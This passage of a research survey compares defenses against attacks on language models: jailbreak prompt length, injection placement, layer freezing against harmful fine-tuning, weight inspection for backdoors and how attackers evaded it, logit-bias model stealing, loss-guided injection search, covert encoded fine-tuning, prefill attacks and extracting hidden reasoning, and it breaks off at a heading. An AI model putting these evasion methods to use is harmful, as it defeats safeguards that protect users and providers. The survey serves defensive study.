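Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason why short prompts can go a long way. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has a small initial weight α. Each sentence of a prompt written in the style of the ill-behaved component is evidence that the text comes from it. On average, such a sentence raises the log-odds of that component by at least β, a measure of how different the two components are. The ill-behaved component therefore takes over after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. The full theorem guarantees that a prompt of length

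(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

brings the model's behavior within ε of the ill-behaved component's.

The prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of a behavior's rarity, so training that makes a behavior much rarer gives little protection. Making it a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, which comes to between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. In their experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, about three sentences were enough to turn it toward disagreeable answers. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In theory, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction.

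They suggest that limits on prompt length "may serve as guardrails in theory", but a three-sentence cap is too short for almost any product. The theorem also shows only that a prompt of a certain length will work. A shorter one might too, so a cap below that length is not proven safe. In a conversation, the attacker can spread the text over several turns. The model's well-behaved replies mean the attacker needs more text in total, but the paper proves that the attack remains possible.

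More recent experiments have measured how jailbreaks improve as the attacker adds more text. In *LARGO* (2025), an automated method added adversarial text to harmful requests sent to Llama 2-7B. It succeeded on 13% of them with 50 added tokens, 42% with 200 and 65% with 300. A 50-token cap would have made this attack much less successful, but it would also have ruled out most ordinary uses of a chatbot.

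Shorter attacks can work better when the attacker can't experiment on the target. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes attacks developed on Llama 2 and then tried on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, but strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to the other models, probably because longer strings fit quirks of the model they were developed on. A length cap would do little to stop someone attacking a commercial model this way.

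Training a model against long adversarial suffixes takes a lot of memory and time, because the developer has to generate the suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models to refuse harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached. They proved for a simplified model that resistance depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix's length to the training suffix's length. If an attacker quadruples the suffix length, the defender therefore only has to double the length used in training. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training doesn't close any channel to the attacker, but a developer who uses it may not need a strict length cap to deal with long suffixes.

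### Position within the text

A developer might instead control where in the input outside text appears. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions at the start, middle or end of the material an agent read, and in different kinds of files and apps. They counted only cases in which the agent saw the instructions. In tasks using everyday tools, GPT-4o followed the instructions 39.5% of the time when they were at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the rates were 12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0%. Attacks succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the trend was not statistically significant.

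*ToolHazard* (2026) also found that the attacker's instructions worked better when they appeared later in a single tool's response. Across a whole task, however, they succeeded more often when the agent encountered them at an earlier step.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attempts to plant false memories through documents, found a different pattern. It tested an adaptive attack against models protected by a defense called Extreme Spotlighting. On one of its two measures, the attack on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 6% of the time at the very beginning of a document and 3% at the very end, but between 53% and 61% of the time in the body. For GPT-5.5, the rates were between 3% and 8% at every position.

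If attempts were independent, an attacker targeting GPT-4o would need an average of 2.5 attempts per success when restricted to the start of the text, up from 2.0 at the end. An attacker targeting Kimi-K2.6 would need 33 when restricted to the very end of a document, up from about 2 in the body. The second limit would be well worth imposing for Kimi-K2.6, but a developer who applied it to GPT-4o because of that result would move the attacker's text to the position where GPT-4o was most likely to obey it.

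## Experiments on which model weights an attacker may train

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can change how it answers plain requests, without having to find the right words or the right place to put them. This takes very little data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from over 90% to at most 5%. A provider can screen customers' examples and can also restrict which weights those examples change. Researchers have tested several versions of that restriction.

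### Why freezing looked promising

A language model is a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each containing several large matrices of weights. During fine-tuning, a program feeds the model an example and computes the gradient of the desired answer's probability with respect to the weights rather than the input. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction of the gradient.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant of fine-tuning that needs less memory, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the addition has rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It does not protect a model by itself, and attackers can use it too.

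The program freezes a layer by setting that layer's gradient to zero. Freezing looked like a good defense because researchers had traced refusal to small parts of a model. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a few neighboring layers in the middle of the model that were crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They proposed Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes those layers and trains the rest. In their experiments, it preserved much of the model's safety without hurting its performance.

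Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, had already looked for individual weights that matter for safety in Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much the model's refusals depended on each weight, then excluded the weights that ordinary tasks also needed. The safety weights that remained made up about 3% of the model. Deleting them raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while the model kept most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

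Freezing the weights a model needs in order to refuse may not protect refusal. The deletion experiment shows that refusal depends on those weights, but not that an attacker has to change them. Training some other part of the model might override refusal just as well.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the most safety-relevant weights reduced attack success much less when a model was fine-tuned on 50 examples than on 10. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, because even harmless training can weaken refusal. With 10 examples, the attack success rate was 53% with no weights frozen, 34% with the most safety-relevant 48% frozen, and 23% with 67% frozen. With 50 examples, it was 91% with no weights frozen and still 85% with 67% frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism.

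Later work on ordinary customers is a little more encouraging. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a downstream task and then measured its unsafe behavior under direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 with no freezing, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen. They argue that safety is spread over many combinations of weights, so no selection of individual weights captures it well. Their method rewrites each matrix in coordinates that concentrate the safety-relevant part, then freezes 10% of the new coordinates, which lowered the score to 14.7. The result is useful to a provider worried about accidental damage, but the comparison did not include a customer trying to remove refusal.

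### Freezing against a deliberate attack

Lee and colleagues did test an attack by such a customer. They took six models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each with LoRA on 100 harmful requests and answers from a public dataset. The models' refusal rates on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 91–100% before the attack to 0–6% afterwards.

To decide which layers to freeze, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the original model and the attacked one on the same text and, for every token of the reply, replaced the attacked model's activations at one chosen layer with the original's. The attacked model's layers above it then finished the computation. If the model refuses again, the attack's changes to those upper layers are not enough to prevent refusal when they receive the original model's activations.

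Repeating the patching at different layers showed a sharp transition. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 (counting from 0) restored refusal to at most 5%, while patching at layer 15 restored it to between 77% and 91%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the first measured layer at which patching restores at least half as much refusal as it does at the last layer.

They then froze every layer up to roughly that depth (18 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the attack. Refusal rates stayed between 0% and 4% on all six models. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to check whether any protection came from the location of the frozen layers or just from training fewer weights. Refusal rates were close to zero in the control too.

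The result did not depend on LoRA or on their choice of layers. Lee and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on four other models, freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had identified in each. Refusal rates fell from over 92% to between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere worked about as well. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who had evaluated SPPFT on ordinary data and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Together, the results show that a defense that preserves refusals during ordinary fine-tuning can fail completely against someone who trains on harmful answers.

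Patching the newly attacked Llama model showed that freezing layers 0 to 17 had moved the recovery depth from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, it stayed at layer 15, because the attack could still use the original location. The attacker did not plan this rerouting. The training program followed the gradient through whatever weights it was allowed to change, and changed each of them more. In the most restricted of these runs, the total update was 0.55 times as large as in the unrestricted attack, while the average change to each trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large.

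The evidence for such a large move comes from one model. On the other five, Lee and colleagues tested a single frozen boundary, and the recovery depth was two to nine layers above it. All six models still lost their refusals.

### Where the freeze does help

The same freeze works much better when there are only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested this on five of the models, and the table gives the refusal rates, with ranges over repeated training runs.

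| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze up to the recovery depth | Same number of layers frozen at the other end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze preserved nearly all refusals, and its location clearly mattered. On Yi, freezing the layers at either end worked, so that result isn't evidence that the researchers had found the right layers. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, resisted training on 5 and 10 examples without a freeze.

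Five examples were enough to break Llama-3.1-8B without a freeze. When the freeze was applied, ten examples were not enough, but 25 were. The attacker therefore needs at least twice as many examples, and possibly five times as many or more. This increase matters little because anyone can download harmful examples from public datasets. An attacker who repeated the examples more often might also need fewer of them than these results suggest. The program went through the data three times in batches of four, so five examples produced only about six updates to the weights, compared with 75 for a hundred examples.

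The freeze can protect a customer who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples in poorly checked data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, five of them harmful. With the freeze, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without it, and learned the intended task almost as well. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, refusal fell to between 8% and 14% despite the freeze. A provider could reasonably adopt the freeze to protect against accidents, but an attacker can choose to include more harmful examples.

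Much stricter freezes stopped even the 100-example attack on two of the models. With only the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-7B kept 33% to 50% refusal, and OLMo-2-13B kept 71% to 78%. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B kept 66% to 73%, and OLMo-2-13B kept 90% to 96%. On the other four models, training a single layer was enough to cut refusal to 13% or less. Training only the bottom four layers broke refusal on all six models, so a freeze that covers the middle of the network and leaves the bottom open is a poor design. A provider would also have to find out how much a paying customer can still teach a model when only one layer in 40 is trainable.

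Refusal rates understate the effect of the freeze. Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to rate the replies. On all six models, the attack with the freeze produced fewer unsafe replies than the unrestricted attack. The difference was slight on Llama, where the unsafe share fell from 94–98% to 89–92%, but on OLMo-2-13B it fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of these replies repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, without using any of the phrases that counted as a refusal. On Qwen2.5-14B with one trainable layer, refusal fell to between 7% and 10%, but Llama-Guard rated at most 3% of the replies unsafe, so the attacker gained very little usable help from removing the refusals.

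### Inspecting the weights afterwards

A provider that runs the training has both the original and the new weights, so it can subtract one from the other to see exactly what the customer's data changed. Lee and colleagues tried to use this difference to repair the model. They used singular value decomposition to split the change in each matrix into simple components ordered by size. After short LoRA training on only the attention matrices, removing the two largest components restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models.

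The repair was fragile. On Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in the first setting, 74% when the attack trained more kinds of matrix, and 35% when that attack also ran for eight passes through the data instead of three. Neither change to the attack was aimed at the defense. An adaptive attacker reduced the recovery to zero by adding a term to the training objective that spread the changes from training evenly over many components.

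Spreading the change leaves a trace, however. For components of size s₁, s₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

(Σsᵢ²)² / Σsᵢ⁴.

The ratio equals 1 if a single component makes up the whole change, and 16 if 16 contribute equally. Lee and colleagues divided it by the LoRA rank to get a score between 0 and 1. They calibrated a detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, none of which scored above 0.554. The spread attacks scored about 0.97. Even when the researchers weakened the spreading term about 300-fold, the score stayed above 0.80, so an attacker could not evade the detector this way and still beat the repair.

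The detector nonetheless caught only 3 of the 14 attacks on which the repair had failed. All three were spread attacks, in which the attacker works hard to evade the repair. It missed one attack of another type and ten ordinary fine-tunes, in which the attacker just trains for longer. The weight changes from these fine-tunes looked much like those from harmless training.

Other inspectors look for backdoors, which are hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears in its input. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with those from several harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, because all fine-tunes tend to amplify some of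 the same tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

An attacker can also freeze the layers that the inspector reads, which ought to remove the evidence from them. Khilar found that the method still recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker froze the early layers. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker froze layers beyond the inspected region and filled them with other changes. In eight of those models, these changes were random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. A second attacker added the inspector's score to the training objective as a penalty and also escaped detection without weakening the backdoor. In those models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the weights, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it, although the attacker could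 then train against that as well.

The models had at most about 500 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs certain networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Those proofs do not cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor through training data. Inspection may therefore be easier if customers can change a model only through a training service and cannot submit weights they have edited themselves.

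### Keeping the weights close to the original

Some defenses let every weight change but limit how far the weights move overall. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) stress-tested this idea in *Safety Anchor* by training Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the straight-line distance between the new weights and the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful replies to unseen malicious requests rose from 8% to 73%.

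Learning an ordinary task without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. A distance cap loose enough for normal customers would therefore have left ample room for this attack. A limit on how far the model's internal activations moved was no better. Their average distance from the original stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%.

Next, Lu and colleagues restricted the direction of the change. They allowed only updates of the form BAᵀ, where A was a fixed random vector and B was a trainable vector. They tried eight random choices of A, and each time the trained model gave harmful replies to more than 65% of malicious requests. If only a few directions in the weights led to harmful behavior, a random A would almost certainly have missed them. The eight updates were also nearly at right angles to one another, so blocking the direction of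 one would have done almost nothing to stop the other seven.

### Redundancy

These results make sense if many different settings of the network's weights produce nearly the same behavior. This redundancy lets an attack work through other weights when some are off limits. It can work even when the attacker is restricted to a random direction. Let G be the gradient of the harmful objective for one weight matrix, and suppose the attacker can add only BAᵀ, where A is a fixed random vector and B is trained. The gradient for B is GA, which is zero only if A is at right angles to every row of G. This practically never happens with a random vector, so training can almost always make some progress.

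Training progresses more slowly than it would without the restriction. If A has length 1 and the matrix has 4,096 columns, GA has on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of G, or about 1/64 of its length. The same √(k/d) rule applied to the image attacks, but those changes had to be too small to notice. Nobody inspects weights that way, so an attacker can make larger changes and compensate for a poor direction with more training. This fits the larger changes per matrix that Lee and colleagues measured.

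In an attack tree, the easiest route into a network with many interchangeable routes may take only slightly less effort than the next easiest, so closing one route achieves little. The OLMo models with one trainable layer show that this redundancy has limits, and the difference in effort has to be measured experimentally for each model.

A better plan would be to find a step that every route has to use. Lu and colleagues propose the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Their defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, first records this state for a few harmful requests, called anchors, in the original model. During fine-tuning, the provider minimizes

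task loss + λ × (average squared distance from the recorded states).

Customers can then change the internal weights, but the state that leads to a refusal has to stay roughly where it was.

When 10% harmful data was mixed into four ordinary tasks, this defense cut the average share of harmful replies from 70.7% to 5.7%. Performance on the tasks was almost the same without the defense (78.1) and with it (78.2). A competing method that limits distance between weights left harmful replies at 52.5%. A single anchor was enough to cut the rate from 67.8% to about 6%, apparently because the original model represents very different harmful requests in similar ways.

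Lu and colleagues also tested the bottleneck idea by applying the same penalty at other layers. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of replies were harmful, and at layer 30, 55.9% were. The rate fell to 5.8% only when the penalty was at layer 32, the last one. When the penalty was applied earlier, training could get around it through the remaining layers, much as it did in the freezing experiments.

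This is the most promising result among these defenses, but the attackers were not adaptive. They used standard harmful training and a backdoor with a trigger word, and did not try to design data that would get around the anchors. The recorded state also controls the start of a reply more directly than the rest, so the later part is an obvious place for an adaptive attacker to look for a weakness. It is too early to conclude that every attack must go through the last layer.

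### When the attacker has the weights

A freeze or an anchor penalty restricts an attacker only if someone else runs the training program. When a provider runs it, the customer submits data and can't remove either one. When the developer releases the weights, the attacker runs the program and can turn off the freeze or leave out the penalty. Neither then makes the attack any harder than using ordinary training software.

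Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to build a limit into the released model. They assume that most of the weights are open for training, while a small protected component stays in place. The component sits after the last Transformer layer and blocks the gradients of harmful examples on their way back to the earlier layers. For an activation vector h and a fixed matrix W, it computes

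(hWhᵀ)h.

Every term in the gradient of this expression contains hW or hWᵀ. The developer collects harmful examples and chooses a symmetric W for which hW is zero on all of them, so the earlier layers learn nothing from those examples. A second module reverses the effect on the output, so the model's answers stay the same.

An exact solution exists only for small collections, between 13 and 91 examples in the tested cases. In practice, the component therefore blocks the gradient whenever the size of hW relative to h falls below a threshold. Without the defense, training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from a jailbreak benchmark raised the attack success rate from 1% to 74%. With the defense, the rate stayed at 1%, and training left the rate unchanged in all six combinations of model and dataset.

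That perfect record came from a test that favored the defense. The attacker trained only the last five Transformer layers, which all come before the component, and the developer's collection already covered the attacker's examples. If the component blocks all of those examples, the layers receive no gradient and the model can't change. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but an attacker with unfamiliar examples would be a harder test. On the most difficult dataset, blocking everything harmful also blocked some harmless examples, leaving only 79% that could still train Qwen3-14B and 69% that could train Llama.

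The threshold can also fail during training, when an attacker who has the weights chooses the learning rate (the size of each training step). Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-14B on data unlike the examples they had used to set the threshold. The component still blocked every harmful example at a learning rate of 0.00004, but at 0.0003 it ended up blocking none because the activations had moved too far.

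The most important restriction is that the threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. It also assumes attackers have few resources, such as one large GPU and about 100 harmful examples. Huang and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that removing the component would take substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true if the developer can merge the component with the surrounding computation, an option they explore in a preliminary way. But the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can work on it offline, with unlimited attempts and no risk that the developer will notice. The defense is weak if removing the component takes few resources, and the experiments do not measure how many it takes.

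## Experiments on what a model's programming interface accepts and returns

Providers of the strongest commercial models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers use the models through a programming interface, or API. An attacker's options therefore depend on which settings the API accepts and which numbers it returns. A provider can remove these features one at a time, so researchers can compare the resources the same attack needs with and without them.

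To choose the next token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ)/Σexp(zⱼ). Some APIs return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Some also accept a logit bias, a number the customer adds to a chosen token's logit, for instance to stop the model using a word. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Many providers also sell fine-tuning and report the training loss, which measures how unlikely the customer's example answers were under the model.

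### Stealing a model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that customers could once copy part of a commercial model by using token probabilities and logit bias together. A model's last layer multiplies the hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which is much larger than h. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while h was 2,048 for OpenAI's older babbage model. Every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W, so once an attacker has collected h independent lists, any further list is a combination of those. Counting the independent lists reveals h, which hints at the model's size. Singular value decomposition then recovers W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

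No commercial API returned all the logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token R. For each of the four,

zᵢ − zR = log pᵢ − log pR − B,

so one query revealed four logits relative to the reference. They extracted the last layer of OpenAI's ada for $4 and babbage's for $12. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct they recovered only h, for about $200, and estimated that the whole layer would cost $2,000.

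The experiments also measured how well an attacker could recover logits from an API with fewer features. The costs in the table's second and third rows are rough because they are the first row's costs scaled by the number of queries.

| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Last layer of babbage | Last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit bias and top five probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 | $12 | $2,000 |
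| Logit bias and top probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 | About $50 | About $8,000 |
| Logit bias only | 3.7 | 18.0 | About $180 | About $30,000 |
| No logit bias | None of these attacks works | – | – | – |

Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both logit bias and token probabilities cuts the attack's cost about tenfold, somewhat less than the table implies. Withdrawing the probabilities does not stop the attack, because the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks it. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the money. The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was under 400 million queries with both features and nearly 6 billion with logit bias alone.

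Removing logit bias would block every version of the attack in the paper, but developers use this setting to control a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. They also warn that other settings, such as the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens), might leak logits over many queries. Since June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 has rejected any temperature except the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give no reason for the change.

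After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which found the same weakness independently, concluded that the more effective protections tend to interfere with permitted uses or require expensive changes to the model. A year later, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the probability of the top token. An attacker could therefore still find any other token's probability by searching for the smallest bias that made it the top token, and each extra query halved the remaining error. The attacker in that paper wants to reconstruct a hidden prompt, which would be a more serious loss than one layer of weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no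 immediate practical consequences of losing the layer alone.

### What leaks when the API returns only text

In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploited rounding to recover the actual values of a model's logits through an API that accepts logit bias but returns no probabilities. Without rounding, an attacker should learn only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the winning token, whatever the bias.

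Computers usually store these scores in a 32-bit format with limited precision, where the gap between neighboring storable numbers doubles at each power of two, such as 32. By choosing biases that bring two tokens' scores close to such a boundary, an attacker can make the model's choice between them depend on the actual size of the logits. If the model always picks the top token, an attacker who knows the range the logits fall in can recover an exact pair of logits in at most 52 queries. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model, on each of three programs for serving models. Chen and Gong also extracted the output layer of another small model from its token choices alone.

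The server can easily remove the constant by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. In controlled tests, this stopped every leak of the constant that Chen and Gong had observed, and the model still chose the same tokens. An attacker can still recover the differences between logits.

Returning fewer probabilities may not protect the input either. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits still carried information about the input beyond what the query had asked for. Classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples could extract it with better than chance accuracy, though this is a modest result. Probabilities can also help with jailbreaks. *JULI* (2025) describes one that feeds the top probabilities from an API into a small network. An API that returns no probabilities deprives the network of this input, unless the attacker can recover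 them through logit bias.

### Training loss as a substitute for probabilities

Automated searches for prompt-injection text try many small changes and keep whichever makes the attacker's desired output most likely. Token probabilities measure that likelihood, but several providers had restricted access to them. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) instead used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service. They set the training steps so small that the model barely changed, so the loss indicated how close each candidate text came to producing the output they wanted.

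The experiment used 40 indirect injections from Meta's PurpleLlama benchmark. A control ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table gives the success rate of the best version of the text that each search found, averaged across the 40 examples.

| Injection text | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, unmodified | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
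| Search guided by the loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Slightly more than half of the improvement over the original text came from using the loss. The rest came from trying many random variants and keeping the best, which an attacker can do without a fine-tuning service. The random search took about 15 minutes per example. The search guided by the loss needed 90 fine-tuning requests per example, which took 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for fine-tuning, so the only expense was checking the results, which cost less than $10 for all the attacks.

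The loss signal mattered even less when the attacker reused text on a different model. Text optimized on Gemini 1.5 Flash using the loss succeeded 89.0% of the time against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for text from the random search. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have been better at following instructions, including injected ones.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In April 2025 Google raised the minimum learning rate to rule out tiny training steps, and required batches of at least four examples so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January 2025, though the researchers had not reported the problem to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change.

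Developers watch the loss to see whether training is working, and small steps can make training more stable. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubted that restricting the settings was a workable general defense. Google's limits remove only the extreme settings and leave the loss visible, so developers lose less than they would if the loss were hidden. The limits stop the published attack, but Labunets and colleagues report no test of an attack adapted to them.

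### Screening the training examples

A fine-tuning service can also screen what customers upload, which rules out training on openly harmful examples. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) evaded this screening with a dataset in which every example looked innocuous. Together, the examples taught the model to answer encoded harmful requests with encoded harmful replies. After this training, GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. The attack escaped detection by dataset inspection, safety tests of the finished model, and classifiers on its inputs and outputs.

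A provider might try to detect encoded text because it looks strange. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, constructed attacks whose training data consist entirely of ordinary, harmless text, which the attacker can collect from the model before fine-tuning it. The attacker encodes the harmful information in the choice between harmless variants. If an answer could have either of two equally innocent wordings, the choice can carry one bit, and many such choices can carry a message. The attacker's later queries and the model's replies look just as ordinary.

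The argument applies to every check that judges examples one at a time. An honest customer might have uploaded any of these examples, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject honest customers' data. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because no single example contains anything harmful to detect. The argument does not apply to checks that compare examples with one another or look at all of an account's activity together. Testing the finished model is difficult because the tester does not know the attacker's code. Freezing layers does not depend on how the examples look, but it failed even against openly harmful ones.

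Screening still makes an attack harder for someone who would otherwise download a harmful dataset and upload it unchanged, because they now need the expertise to design a covert one. Most of this effort is needed only once, though, and attackers need far less of it after somebody shares a working method.

### Prefilling

Developers use prefilling to skip introductory remarks, force an answer into a particular data format or keep a model in character, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. An attacker can use it to start a harmful answer as if the model had already agreed to help.

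*J-Anchor* (2026) suggests why this works. In the four models it studied, the internal signal for refusal faded much faster than the signal that the request was harmful as the attacker-written opening went on. Restoring the lost refusal signal made attacks much less successful, with little effect on ordinary answers.

Prefilling has been a known weakness for years, but *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found it still reliably drew harmful answers from a wide range of recent models. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive prefill attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against several leading models, including closed ones that allowed prefilling. It advises providers of closed models to sanitize or block anything users write in the model's part of the conversation.

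Training the model to resist is less reliable. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained five models with a method meant for ordinary jailbreaks, then prefilled their answers to harmful requests with 5 to 25 tokens. The training lowered the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B stayed above 83%. Another option is a classifier that reads only the user's request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small open-weight models, argues that prefilling can't affect such a classifier because the prefilled text comes after the request.

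Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models, starting with Claude 4.6, which returns an error when a request uses it. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that developers were given no deprecation period. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, also reject prefilling. Anthropic announced this in the release notes without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether security was the motive. Google had not withdrawn prefilling by July 2026. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that every Gemini model they tested still accepted it, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

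ProAndMax wrote a workaround that turns the prefilled text into an instruction to begin the answer with it. This is good enough for many developers but much less useful to an attacker, because the model can refuse an instruction. Withdrawing prefilling therefore removes real control over the answer. Nobody can withdraw it from a model with public weights, because whoever runs the model can write any opening they like.

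### Getting hidden reasoning through an older model

An older model that still supports a feature can weaken the protection of a newer one. Leading models reason at length before they answer. Providers hide the full reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output. To avoid storing the reasoning themselves, providers send it to the customer encrypted, and the customer returns it with the next request. Panfilov and colleagues found that a provider's weaker models often accepted encrypted reasoning from its stronger ones and could be induced to write it out in plain text.

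The researchers used Haiku 4.5 to read the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. They estimated that reading 10,000 traces would cost about $720 at Haiku's prices. A single fixed prompt was enough for Haiku, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna took several prompts, repeated attempts and other workarounds. The attack also exposed other people's secrets. Among 6,708 session logs that users had published online, 4.9% contained at least one sensitive item in the encrypted reasoning. None of the other Claude models tested could read Claude Fable 5's reasoning.

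After Panfilov and colleagues notified the providers, the same attacks stopped working. Anthropic has since made its newer models check that a customer returns encrypted reasoning with the same conversation that preceded it. On some of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation may have to change their software. They can avoid an error by dropping the reasoning, but this can make later answers considerably more expensive. Anthropic expects the change to make distillation harder but does not claim to have prevented it.

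### Which withdrawals removed something the attacker needed

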